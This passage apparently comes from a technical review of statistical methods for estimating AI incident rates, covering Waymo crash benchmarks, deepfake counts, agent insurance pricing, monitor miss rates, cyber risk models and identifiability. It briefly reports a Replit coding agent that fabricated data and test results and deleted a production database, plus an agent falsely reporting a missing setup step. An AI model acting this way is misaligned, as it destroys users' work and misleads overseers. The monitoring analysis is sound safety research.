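That review also fits a simpler model to California data. In this model, the log of the disengagement rate per mile changes by a constant β each month. If e^β were 0.95, the rate would fall by 5% a month, or 46% over a year.

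Disengagements are much more common than crashes, so they give the analyst more data to fit. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) treats their rate as a proxy for reliability. But a company can lower the rate without making its cars safer, by choosing easier roads or telling its safety drivers to intervene less often.

The choice of curve matters most in forecasts. Suppose an assistant's rate halves in its first year, from 0.6 to 0.3 incidents per million sessions. If it falls by a constant percentage, it will be 0.15 after another year. The Musa-Okumoto model, which Min and colleagues also tried, has the form

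λ₀(t) = c / (1 + dt)

With c = 0.6 and d = 1 per year, it gives the same first-year fall but a rate of 0.20 after the second year. A company with too few incidents to tell these curves apart can instead give old records less weight. If the company in the example counts last year's records at half weight, it adds 6 incidents and 20 million sessions to the prior. The estimate becomes 8/24 = 0.33 incidents per million sessions, with a wider interval.

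Late reports distort the trend in the other direction. Let F(d) be the share of reports that arrive within *d* days of an incident. Nowcasting replaces a recent month's count *k* with k / F(d), so one recorded incident with F(d) = 0.4 becomes an estimate of 2.5. A better method keeps the recorded count and adds log F(d) to the regression as a second offset. This lowers the expected number of recorded incidents in recent months, and a single report still counts as weak evidence.

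Both methods depend on the delay curve. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal curve and corrected the last six months of data. They chose six months because 95% of the delays in their data were shorter, but their fitted curve implies that only about 82% of reports arrive within that time. The two figures would lead to quite different corrections for an incident count several months old.

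### Waymo's crash rate against human drivers

Waymo has published the largest estimate of this kind for a deployed AI system. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Its *Safety Impact* page gives a rate of 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the miles driven, that is about 180 crashes, 82% fewer than the about 1,020 that human drivers would have had.

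With 180 crashes, chance adds little uncertainty. A Poisson interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.58 to 0.78 crashes per million miles, which puts the reduction between 79% and 85%. Crashes with serious injuries are much rarer, and Waymo reports 95% fewer of them, or about 3 instead of 58. Chance alone could put that reduction anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately because it has driven too few miles.

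The human benchmark is the less certain side of the comparison. Waymo starts with police crash records and state mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its own figures cover, which excludes freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles whose miles are both in the denominator. Nationally, there are 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but 1.9 crashes. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the human rate of crashes would make Waymo's relative rate look nearly twice as high.

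Waymo next raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, because a federal study estimated that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would be 74%. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities and that it could not easily put a confidence interval on the 32%. It does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

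Waymo weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human benchmark differs greatly between cities, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rates in its five areas all lie between 0.52 and 0.86. Much of the variation in the reported reductions, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, therefore comes from differences in the human benchmark. The mileage data are yearly averages, so Waymo could not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

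The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, accounted for unreported crashes by adjusting the companies' record rather than adding crashes to the human one. Its researchers read the crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and removed those that an ordinary driver would not have reported to the police, which left only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo's rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. For injury crashes, its overall rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own figure.

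This agreement is good evidence that the reduction is real, although IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage. Outsiders can't check Waymo's competitors in the same way because those companies don't publish their driverless miles. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends Waymo's figures but accepts that outside analysis would be more credible. Waymo publishes the crash list and mileage needed for such an analysis.

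*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids using mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. If Waymo prevents one type of crash more effectively than others, that type should make up a smaller share of the remaining crashes. The study found this for intersection and single-vehicle crashes. In Waymo's own data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down 96%, while rear-end injury crashes are down only 48%. Comparing shares can't show whether the total number of crashes has fallen, but it provides a check unaffected by errors in mileage.

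Critics mostly object to what Waymo compares itself with. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the more general point that comparing rates per mile is valid only if the roads and conditions also match. Waymo's benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. This is appropriate for estimating how robotaxis change road safety overall, but a robotaxi often replaces a professional driver.

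Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* presents a report that uses professional drivers as the benchmark. According to Gothamist, the report found that Waymo's cars nationwide had serious crashes at 1.5 times the rate of New York's for-hire fleet. This is weak evidence, because it compares driving in different cities and the researchers point to discrepancies in New York's data. City Journal argues that a closer reading of the report favours the robotaxis. Waymo says no public data allow a full comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

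Comparing Waymo with all cars could also favor Waymo because its cars are newer than average. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, therefore also compared Waymo with recent models that have modern driver assistance. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those models and 92% fewer than all cars, so the choice of comparison group made little difference.

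None of these comparisons measures the risk of the software now on the road, because Waymo pools every release since driverless service began. The average could hide a more dangerous one. In 10 million miles, a typical release would have about 7 injury crashes and one twice as dangerous would have about 13, a difference that chance could easily hide. Waymo has separate tests for approving new releases.

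### Deepfake incidents per GitHub star

For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues took 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering March 2017 to September 2025. Their exposure index adds up the GitHub bookmarks, called stars, of eight deepfake programs, and a star loses half its weight every 24 months. They then fitted a negative binomial regression with this index as the offset:

log μ_t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂t² + β₃M_t + log S_t

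Here S_t is the star index, *t* is time measured from the middle of the period, and M_t is the number of Google searches for "deepfake", in standard deviations from its mean. The M_t term allows for the possibility that people report more incidents when deepfakes are in the news.

None of the three slopes was statistically significant at the 5% level. An increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 1.88 times as many incidents, but the 95% interval runs from 0.85 to 4.2. The coefficient on t², which would show acceleration, was 0.068 (p = 0.055). Abraham and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that the incident rate is accelerating, and it doesn't support a much stronger claim.

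They also set the dispersion, α, to 1.5 instead of the value that fitted best, although the records are about 200,000 times as probable with α = 0.5. They said that values below 1 left too little variation in the residuals, the gaps between observed and expected counts, which they needed for the next step. This is hard to reconcile with their other results. The ratio they used to measure leftover variation was 1.85 for the Poisson model, which is equivalent to α = 0, and 0.48 at α = 1.5, so a value in between should leave more variation than 1.5 does.

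An algorithm then searched the residuals for abrupt changes. It found that in March 2022 incidents rose above the level the model predicted, and on average they stayed above it for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues repeated the analysis with four values of α, three half-lives for the stars, and a range of settings for the algorithm. The date of the break moved by up to six months, but a quiet period followed by a lasting higher level appeared every time. They conclude that the signal is robust enough to use as a diagnostic input.

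Those tests show that the result does not depend on particular settings, but not that GitHub stars measure how many deepfakes people make, because every version of the analysis uses the same stars. A star records a programmer's interest. Someone who makes deepfakes with a phone app adds nothing to the index, and someone who makes thousands with one of the eight programs adds at most a few stars. If the number of deepfakes grew 100-fold and each remained equally likely to cause harm, but the index grew only 10-fold, incidents per unit of exposure would appear to rise tenfold, and changing the half-life or α would not reveal the error.

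Rescaling the index may make this worse. Abraham and colleagues rescaled it to run from 10 to 100 to make it easier to read. If the lowest month became 10 and the highest 100, measured exposure grew exactly tenfold over the period, regardless of how much the number of stars changed. An offset depends on these ratios, so the rescaling can change the estimated incident rate.

The proxy also determines how risky the latest months appear. From February to September 2025 there were 13.2 incidents a month, more than in any earlier period the algorithm identified. Relative to the star index, however, the risk had returned to about its long-run average. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky or the index had simply grown faster than the incidents. Answering that would require an independent measure of use, such as downloads or the number of deepfakes that platforms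 detect, for at least part of the period.

Their forecasts do not settle the question. They dropped the exposure measure and extrapolated the monthly counts with three standard methods, which gave forecasts of 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month over the following year. The 95% intervals of the lowest and highest forecasts, 0 to 6 and 12 to 21, do not overlap.

### Pricing insurance for AI agents

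Insurers need an incident rate for each customer, but most customers have had few claims or none. They also need to know how much each customer uses its agents. Company size and revenue, the usual substitutes, can be poor measures of use, since a small start-up might have hundreds of agents dealing with customers while a large bank uses one to summarise documents. Trout and colleagues propose measuring use directly, by the number of calls to the AI model or the amount of text it processes. They compare this to commercial car insurance, where a device in the vehicle records how people drive. Model providers and cloud companies already hold most of these data, so insurers would need agreements with them.

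The company's posterior shows how such a price could work. Suppose an average incident costs $20,000 and the insurer keeps 10% of the premium as profit. Leaving out adjustments for the system's design, the sector and shared failures, the premium for 60 million sessions is

60 × 0.318 × $20,000 / (1 − 0.10) ≈ $424,000

This comes to about $7 per thousand sessions. If use reached 90 million sessions, a usage-based premium would rise to $636,000, while one based on last year's revenue would stay the same and the insurer would undercharge. Usage-based pricing would also stop light users from subsidising heavy ones.

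For a customer without a claims history, Trout and colleagues would estimate the incident rate from performance tests that simulate normal use, and the potential cost of an incident from red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. The credibility formula can combine performance test results with later claims. The insurer treats the test result as the prior and decides how many real sessions it should count as. If it counts as 4 million sessions, the customer's own record would soon outweigh it, but at 400 million that would take years. The insurer can't know the right number at first, but can learn it by comparing test scores with later claims across many customers.

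Usage data can also show when a customer's risk has changed during the year. Trout and colleagues list signs such as a switch to a different model, disabled content filters, or an agent that starts giving financial advice after months of basic customer support. The number of calls alone would not show these changes. A thousand calls to read documents also carry less risk than a thousand calls to make payments, so the insurer would need a separate rate for each kind of action and would have even fewer claims for estimating each rate.

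Insurers also want to know whether the rate is falling across the industry. Trout and colleagues built one index of incidents and another of usage for the most capable AI systems from 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year, but usage grew much faster, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%. The ratio still fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two data sources. As with the deepfakes, this shows only that the result does not depend on a particular source. The incident index mixes actual harms with lawsuits and banned accounts, and Trout and colleagues consider it a weak measure.

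The size of the fall depends heavily on the choice of data. The ratio of incidents in the AI Incident Database to business spending on AI models fell by 91% in two years. The only comparison within a single company uses OpenAI's content moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message, which fell by 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. An insurer that set its prices using the first figure would charge far less than one that used the second.

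## How are models with several hidden steps fitted?

An insurer with five claims can make only a rough estimate of the claim rate until more claims arrive. But most harms come at the end of a chain of events, and the earlier events are usually far more common. Before an AI agent deletes a customer's database, it has to choose the wrong command, and the command has to get past the company's checks. If the company records each step, it can estimate the probability of each one separately and multiply them.

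*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a reactor safety study published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. The study combined fault trees, which start from an accident and work backwards to the failures that could cause it, with event trees, which start from one failure and follow what might happen next. Failures of individual components were common enough to count, though large accidents were too rare.

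### Separating two probabilities

Suppose a company's agent carries out 10 million tasks in a year, and five of them end in harm. A monitor screens the agent's actions, and over the year it stops 1,000 unsafe ones in time. Let *p* be the probability that a task leads to an unsafe action, and *q* the probability that the monitor misses such an action. If every missed action causes harm, the expected number of harms is

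10,000,000 × p × q

The product *pq* can be estimated from the five harms, at about 5 in 10 million, but *p* and *q* can't be estimated separately. The agent might act unsafely in one task in 1,000 and have a monitor that misses 0.05% of unsafe actions, or it might equally act unsafely in one task in 100,000 and have a monitor that misses 5%.

The log of stopped actions makes it possible to estimate *p* and *q* separately, because the expected number of stopped actions is 10,000,000 × *p* × (1 − *q*). There were 1,005 unsafe actions in all, so *p* is about 1 in 10,000 tasks. The monitor missed 5 of the 1,005, so *q* is about 0.5%.

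The estimate of *p* is much more precise than the estimate of *q*. The 95% interval for *p* runs from about 0.94 to 1.07 per 10,000 tasks, while the interval for *q* runs from 0.16% to 1.2% because that estimate still depends on five events. The forecast of next year's harms if nothing changes depends on the same five events, so the log doesn't improve it.

Records of stopped actions also help when the rate of unsafe actions changes. If an update doubles that rate, the company should expect one harm instead of half a harm over the next million tasks, a difference too small to detect. But it should also expect about 200 stopped actions instead of 100, which it would almost certainly notice. It can then double its forecast of harms without waiting for them to occur, provided the monitor catches the new unsafe actions as reliably as the old ones.

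This calculation assumes that the company logs every action the monitor stops. If it logs only half of them, *p* is twice as high as calculated and *q* about half as high, but their product is still correct. The calculation also assumes that every missed action causes harm. If only one in ten does, the monitor missed 50 actions and its miss rate is nearly 5%, but both counts would be the same. The company could check the monitor directly by planting unsafe actions in test tasks and counting how many get through, although planted actions may be easier to spot than real ones.

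### Scenario models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

It is harder to find a record for each step when the harm comes from criminals. Victims see only the attacks on themselves, and attackers have no reason to publish their failures. Murray and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with expert judgement. Their risk model for a given type of attack is

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

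The number of attackers and the number of attempts are separate factors because AI could draw in new criminals or let existing ones work faster. Errors in the four factors multiply, so if the experts overestimate each one by 50%, the estimated damage will be about five times too high.

The probability of success is itself a product of probabilities, one for each step of the attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios. It takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 categories. The paper includes a step only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail, and it leaves out steps whose success another factor already covers.

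The modellers drew most of the baseline, meaning the level of risk without AI, from past rates and case studies published by police, government agencies, security companies and the specialist press. Most of these figures are a few years old, which suits a baseline meant to describe attacks before criminals used AI widely. One outside expert then reviewed each scenario. To test this review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the test covered only one person and three numbers.

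Murray and colleagues estimated the effect of AI from expert judgement. They asked experts to translate scores on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into the quantities in the model. A typical question was how likely a step would be to succeed if a particular benchmark task were the hardest the attacker's AI could solve. The experts gave each answer as a best guess with a range.

The two benchmarks cover technical skills, and neither measures how well an AI can deceive people, so the experts had to extrapolate for some steps. The scores used for the best available AI date from October 2025, so the modellers would have to update them to describe today's systems.

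Collecting estimates from experts is slow. The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each had to make 50 estimates, for ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, and then revise them after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers prompted a language model to play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

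Humans and a language model were both used to estimate the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. The method of estimation can therefore affect the result more than any single step in the attack.

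The human estimates also varied most for quantities, which have no upper limit. An expert who disagrees with everyone else ought to give a wider range, but the correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers. The modellers fit a distribution to each expert's best guess and range, and the program then repeats these steps:

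1. Pick one expert at random.
2. Draw a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions.
3. Multiply the values to get an annual damage.

For quantities without an upper limit, the mean of the fitted distribution is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the lowest value is 10 attackers, the most likely 20 and the highest 120, the mean is 35. Multiplying everyone's most likely values instead of the means would therefore underestimate the expected damage.

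### What the independence assumption does

The experts estimate the probability of each step given that the attack has succeeded so far. The product of such conditional probabilities is exactly the probability that the whole attack succeeds, even if the steps are not independent. However, the program draws the uncertain values separately, which assumes that those values are independent of one another.

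Suppose an attack has four steps, and an expert thinks each has either a 20% or an 80% chance of success, with equal probability. If the program draws the four values separately, the average chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.5^4, or about 6%. But the expert may be unsure about all four steps for the same reason, such as not knowing how good AI is at this kind of work. The values would then be either all 20% or all 80%, and the average would be (0.2^4 + 0.8^4) / 2, or about 21%, so drawing them separately would understate the risk by more than a factor of three.

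Independence has the opposite effect when an attacker can choose between routes. If two independent routes each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 51%. If both depend on the same weakness, the chance is still 30%.

Jackson and colleagues say that modellers can rarely justify assuming independence, because an AI that is good at one step tends to be good at others. But a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be linked, and each link must be estimated. Murray and colleagues capture part of the dependence by tying the estimates to benchmark scores and by taking all the values in a draw from the same expert, which keeps a pessimistic expert's estimates together. Their models omit other links. For instance, a type of attack that succeeds more often should attract more attackers, but the models vary the success rate and the number of attackers separately.

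The simulated range also covers only the experts' uncertainty about average values. Actual damage would vary more from year to year, particularly if a few attacks cause most of it. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate the risk in such cases.

Records inform these models, but nobody has yet fitted one as a whole, which would mean adjusting its parameters together until the predicted damage matched recorded losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls its results illustrative and warns readers not to treat them as forecasts.

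### Networks that combine judgement with records

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes gradually replacing expert judgement with data. In its Bayesian networks, an expert's estimate counts as an imaginary sample, much as the prior did for the incident rate. The more confident the expert, the larger the sample. Suppose an expert expected the company's monitor to miss 2% of unsafe actions, and was as confident as someone who had watched it handle 500 of them. The estimate counts as 10 misses and 490 catches. Adding the 5 misses and 1,000 catches in the log gives 15 misses in 1,505 actions, or about 1%.

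This simple addition works only if the log records every variable in the network. Suppose it records that an action was unsafe, but often doesn't record whether the cause was the user's instructions or the agent's own mistake. The paper suggests using the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which starts from guessed probabilities and uses them to divide each unlabelled case between the possible causes. It then re-estimates the probabilities from these divided counts and repeats both steps until the probabilities barely change. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but a poor starting guess can still lead to poor estimates.

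The scenario models also use Bayesian networks, but mainly to multiply probabilities along one chain of attack. The proposal's networks are meant to cover a wider system, including defences and other conditions that affect whether a threat becomes intolerable, so they need far more data. If a variable depends on five others with three possible values each, the analyst needs a separate set of probabilities for each of 243 combinations. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

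*News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026) starts from real records, using news items from the OECD's archive of AI incidents. A small language model extracted the system involved, its purpose, the hazard and the people at risk, and a program turned these terms into a probabilistic model that users can query. The researchers chose the language model by comparing three candidates on 100 items they had labelled by hand.

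The probabilities in this model are shares of news items. In the example output, facial recognition has a 33% probability of "unacceptable" risk, 17% of "high", 17% of "limited" and 33% of "minimal", using categories from the EU AI Act. As few as six news items could produce those figures. One rule flags a system for monitoring if at least 30% of its items fall under "unacceptable", so it would flag facial recognition regardless of how many times the technology had been used.

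Such shares could still supply one step in a longer chain, such as the probability that an incident involves discrimination given that an incident has occurred. The analyst would have to assume that journalists are equally likely to cover every kind of incident, and would need other data for the incident rate. The published formula for linked hazards also contains an error. It divides the number of items in which the source and target appear together by the number that mention the source, which gives the probability of the target given the source, but Fumagalli and colleagues label it the probability of the source given the target. They present the program as a proof of concept and do not test it against later incidents.

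### Risk levels that change without notice

All these models treat the probabilities as fixed, but a faulty update can suddenly make an agent more dangerous without anyone noticing. A hidden-state model instead infers the current level of risk from the log day by day.

Suppose the agent does 100,000 tasks a day. The monitor stops about 10 unsafe actions a day when the agent is in its normal state and about 20 when it is in a degraded state. A normal agent has a 1% chance each day of becoming degraded, and it then stays degraded until someone repairs it. Suppose the agent was normal yesterday and the monitor stops 18 actions today. A count of 18 is about 12 times as probable in the degraded state as in the normal one, but the degraded state had only a 1% chance before the count was known, so its probability rises only to 11%. If the monitor stops 18 again tomorrow, the probability rises to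 61%.

The company can estimate the two rates and the 1% from old logs by expectation-maximisation, treating each day's state as the missing label. Unless the logs cover several degraded periods, the company can learn very little about how often they begin.

CENTRY, the model by Banerjee and Raju, has many more hidden variables. One set changes quickly and describes the interaction between the AI system and its surroundings. Three other sets change slowly and represent risks from the system's data, its hardware and the AI model itself. CENTRY predicts what the system will do, measures how far the actual behaviour differs, and searches for changes in the slow variables that could explain the difference. It then updates its parameters and predicts again.

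Computing the likelihood exactly is usually impractical with so many hidden variables, so the program maximises the evidence lower bound, a quantity that can never exceed the log of the likelihood. Banerjee and Raju accept that behaviour alone may not show which of the three sources caused a problem. They allow investigators to add records in which the cause is known, which would help. They support CENTRY with mathematical guarantees that hold under stated assumptions, and with an illustrative example. None of the seven contributions they list is a fit to real incidents.

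### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent can also become riskier because of its own mistakes. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database, having earlier fabricated data and test results. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, give this as an example of why earlier errors could serve as a warning. They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further ones. In its simplest form the rate at time *t*, called the intensity, is

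λ(t) = μ + Σ α × e^(−β(t − t_i))

Here μ is the baseline rate, and the sum runs over the times t_i of all earlier incidents. Each incident raises the rate by α, and the effect then fades at a speed set by β.

Suppose μ is 0.02 errors a minute, α is 0.05 and β is 0.1. Immediately after a first error, the rate jumps to 0.07, and ten minutes later it has fallen to about 0.04. Each error directly leads to α/β = 0.5 further errors on average. Those lead to others, so an error that arises on its own starts a group of 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 errors on average, including itself. If α/β were 1 or more, the average number of errors would keep growing. A Poisson model with the same long-run average would have a constant rate of 0.04, which is too low just after an error and too high during a quiet period.

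To fit the model, the analyst chooses the parameters that maximise

log L = Σ log λ(t_i) − ∫ λ(t) dt

The first term is large if the model gave a high rate when incidents occurred. The second term covers the whole observation period and penalises a model that gave a high rate all the time.

Yan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of incident. In a state error the agent believes something false about its project, and in an action error it tries something inadmissible or beyond its abilities. Each kind can raise the rate of both. The rate of state errors is then

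λ_S(t) = μ_S + Σ φ_SS(t − s) + Σ φ_SA(t − a)

where *s* runs over the times of past state errors and *a* over those of past action errors. The functions φ give the size of each effect and how it fades. A matching equation gives the rate of action errors.

They tested whether accounting for past errors improves predictions on real records. They labelled errors in 163 sessions from AgentLogs, a collection of logs from coding agents on GitHub, and held back 78 of these sessions, containing 52 errors, to test the fitted models. The times of those errors were about 23,000 times as probable under the model with a memory of past errors as under the same model without that memory, a modest gain of about 21% per error. The 90% interval for the total ratio is wide, with a lower end of only about 20.

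A second test used ODCV-Bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with conflicting goals. Its 950 runs contain 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. Using past failures again improved the predictions. These are laboratory runs, so only AgentLogs provides evidence from actual use.

Even there, most of the incidents are far from harm. In one session an agent tried to read a script from the wrong location and later wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. The labels are provisional, and Yan and colleagues had explored different versions of the model before settling on the larger test set. The fitted models allow past errors to lower the rate as well as raise it, so they are not exactly the Hawkes model above. Better prediction does not prove that one error causes the next, since a difficult task would also produce errors close together.

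The rest of their work uses only simulated data. They trained a program to decide when a human should take over from the agent, and assumed that human checking weakens the effect of past errors. When they made that effect 1.5 times as strong, the share of time under human control rose from 46% to 74%. No one has yet measured from real logs how much checking weakens the effect.

### Simulations without a usable likelihood

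Some processes are easier to simulate than to describe with a formula. Suppose users of the assistant copy a method of misuse from one another while the company blocks the accounts it detects. The company could write an agent-based simulation, in which thousands of simulated users follow simple rules. But to compute the probability that the simulation would produce the company's real record, it would have to add up the probabilities of every possible sequence of who copied whom, which is impractical.

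Jackson and colleagues mention agent-based simulation as a possible alternative to static risk models, without citing one that anybody has fitted to AI incidents. Other fields have two standard methods for fitting such simulations. The first, approximate Bayesian computation, replaces the likelihood with a direct comparison between simulated and real records:

1. Draw a value for each parameter from its prior.
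2. Run the simulation with those values.
3. Summarise the result in a few numbers, such as the total incidents and the number in the worst month.
4. Keep the parameter values if these numbers are close enough to the real ones, and otherwise discard them.
5. Repeat many times. The values kept are an approximate sample from the posterior.

The assistant with 12 incidents in 40 million sessions is a simple example because its exact posterior is known, with a mean of 0.318 incidents per million sessions. A program could reach the same posterior by drawing rates from the same prior, simulating a year's incidents for each, and keeping only the rates that produce exactly 12. It would keep about 3.4% of its runs. Accepting anything from 10 to 14 incidents would keep 17%, and the resulting posterior would have almost the same mean and a slightly wider spread.

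Close matches are much rarer when there are several numbers to match, so the analyst has to accept a looser match or run many more simulations. Using fewer numbers makes matching easier but loses information. For example, the timing of incidents might show whether misuse spread from user to user, which the total alone would not.

The second method, history matching, suits simulations that take hours to run. It looks for parameter values that are clearly wrong and removes them. The analyst first runs the simulation at perhaps a few hundred widely spaced settings, then fits an emulator to the results. An emulator is a fast statistical approximation that predicts the simulation's average output at untried settings and states how uncertain each prediction is. For any setting *x*, the analyst then computes the implausibility:

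I(x) = |z − m(x)| / √(V_e + V_d + V_o)

Here *z* is the real record and m(x) is the emulator's prediction. V_e is the variance due to the emulator's uncertainty, V_d is the variance due to flaws in the simulation, and V_o is the variance due to errors in the record and chance variation in the count. Suppose the record is 12 incidents and the three variances are 9, 4 and 12, so the denominator is 5. A setting with a predicted count of 30 has an implausibility of 3.6, and one with a predicted count of 22 has an implausibility of 2.

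Analysts usually discard settings with an implausibility above 3, because any distribution with a single peak has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of its mean. They then run new simulations in the remaining region, where a new emulator can be more accurate, and repeat this until further rounds remove little. When the record contains several numbers, they often use the largest implausibility, so they keep a setting only if it agrees reasonably well with every number.

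The surviving settings are not equally probable, so they can't be used directly as a posterior. But approximate Bayesian computation needs far fewer runs in the smaller region, because it no longer tries values that fit the record badly. If no setting survives, the simulation cannot reproduce the record within the stated uncertainties, and the company has to change the simulation's rules or reconsider those uncertainties.

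## Which parameters can the records not determine?

In history matching, very different parameter values for a simulation may fit the record equally well, and the fitting program will still return one of them as the best estimate. This problem is easier to miss than a failure to find any values that fit.

In incident data this usually happens because of under-reporting. The company in the example has assumed until now that all its incidents enter the record. Without that assumption, its model is

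expected recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × reporting probability

Incident records alone can't separate the true incident rate from the probability that an incident is reported. Over 40 million sessions, a true rate of 3 incidents per million and a reporting probability of 10% give an expected count of 40 × 3 × 0.10 = 12. A rate of 30 per million and a reporting probability of 1% also give 12. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018) explain this ambiguity in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*. If the true incidents follow a Poisson distribution and each has the same independent chance of entering the record, the recorded count is also Poisson, with a mean that depends only on the product of rate and reporting probability. Every pair with the same product therefore has the same likelihood. One of those pairs has complete reporting, and *Analysis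 and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) notes that this is always a valid solution unless the analyst adds assumptions.

If a company expects 60 million sessions next year, a rate of 3 incidents per million sessions and a reporting probability of 0.1 give a forecast of 18 recorded incidents. A rate of 30 per million and a reporting probability of 0.01 give the same forecast, although the true number of incidents would be 1,800 instead of 180. If a new law raises the reporting probability to 0.5, the company should expect 90 recorded incidents at the lower rate and 900 at the higher rate.

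Whether this matters depends on the forecast. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, note that a model can sometimes make precise predictions even when its parameters are not identifiable. A company staffing its complaints desk under unchanged rules needs only the product of the parameters, but a regulator that wants to know how many people the assistant harms needs the rate itself.

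### Why trends don't help

Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log(recorded) = log(exposure) + log(rate) + log(reporting probability)

Changes over time in the logarithms of exposure, reporting probability and the rate therefore also add up. Suppose recorded incidents double in a year, a rise of 0.69 in the natural logarithm. If exposure tripled (+1.10) and press interest raised the reporting probability by half (+0.41), the rate must have fallen to 44% of its earlier level (−0.81). If exposure grew by half (+0.41) and reporting stayed the same, the rate rose by a third (+0.29). The incident counts determine only the total of 0.69, so they cannot distinguish these two cases.

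Good usage data supply one of the three terms, but the other two still appear only as a sum. If the log of the rate changes by β a month and the log of the reporting probability changes by γ, a regression can estimate β + γ but not β or γ separately.

An explanatory variable can help if the analyst knows which term it belongs to. The number of journalists who cover AI, for example, should affect reporting but not failures. Stoner and colleagues warn that fitting their model does not show which term a variable belongs to, and many variables could belong to either. Abraham and colleagues treated Google searches for "deepfake" as a sign of media attention, but people might also search for the word more because there are more deepfakes.

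### How to detect the problem

Wieland and colleagues distinguish two kinds of non-identifiability. The structural kind occurs when changes in other parameters can fully offset a change in one parameter, so more data of the same kind can't determine their separate values. If the company had recorded 1,200 incidents in 4 billion sessions, it would know the product of rate and reporting probability to within about 6%, but no more about the reporting probability itself than before.

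Practical non-identifiability means there is too little data to determine a parameter. Suppose a new assistant has had no incidents in its first million sessions, and the company is sure it would have recorded any. The incident rate could be one per million sessions or one per billion. Another 40 million sessions would narrow the range.

The profile likelihood can reveal both kinds of non-identifiability. The analyst fixes one parameter at a series of values, fits the others to the record each time, and plots the likelihood of the best fit. If the reporting probability is fixed at 10%, the best-fitting rate for the original assistant is 3 per million, and the probability of exactly 12 recorded incidents is 11.4%. At 1%, the best-fitting rate is 30 per million, and the probability is again 11.4%. The profile is a horizontal line, which indicates structural non-identifiability.

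For the new assistant, the probability of no incidents in a million sessions is e^(−λ), where λ is the rate per million. This probability drops below the usual 95% cut-off when λ is about 1.9, so the rate has an upper limit. At lower rates the probability levels off and never reaches the cut-off. *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology* (2012) gives such a plateau as the sign of practical non-identifiability. Wang and Hao (2026), in *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling*, accordingly call a parameter practically identifiable only if its interval has a limit on both sides. They measure parameters on a logarithmic scale, where zero is infinitely far away.

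Many analysts skip the profile and rely on their software's standard errors, which are calculated from the curvature of the likelihood at the best fit. Wieland and colleagues show cases from biology where these standard errors are misleading. In one, the standard error gave a finite interval for a parameter that the data did not limit on one side, so an analyst would not have noticed the problem. Wang and Hao found that the most common way of calculating the curvature leaves part of it out. In a model of HIV infection, the resulting estimate of a parameter's uncertainty could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

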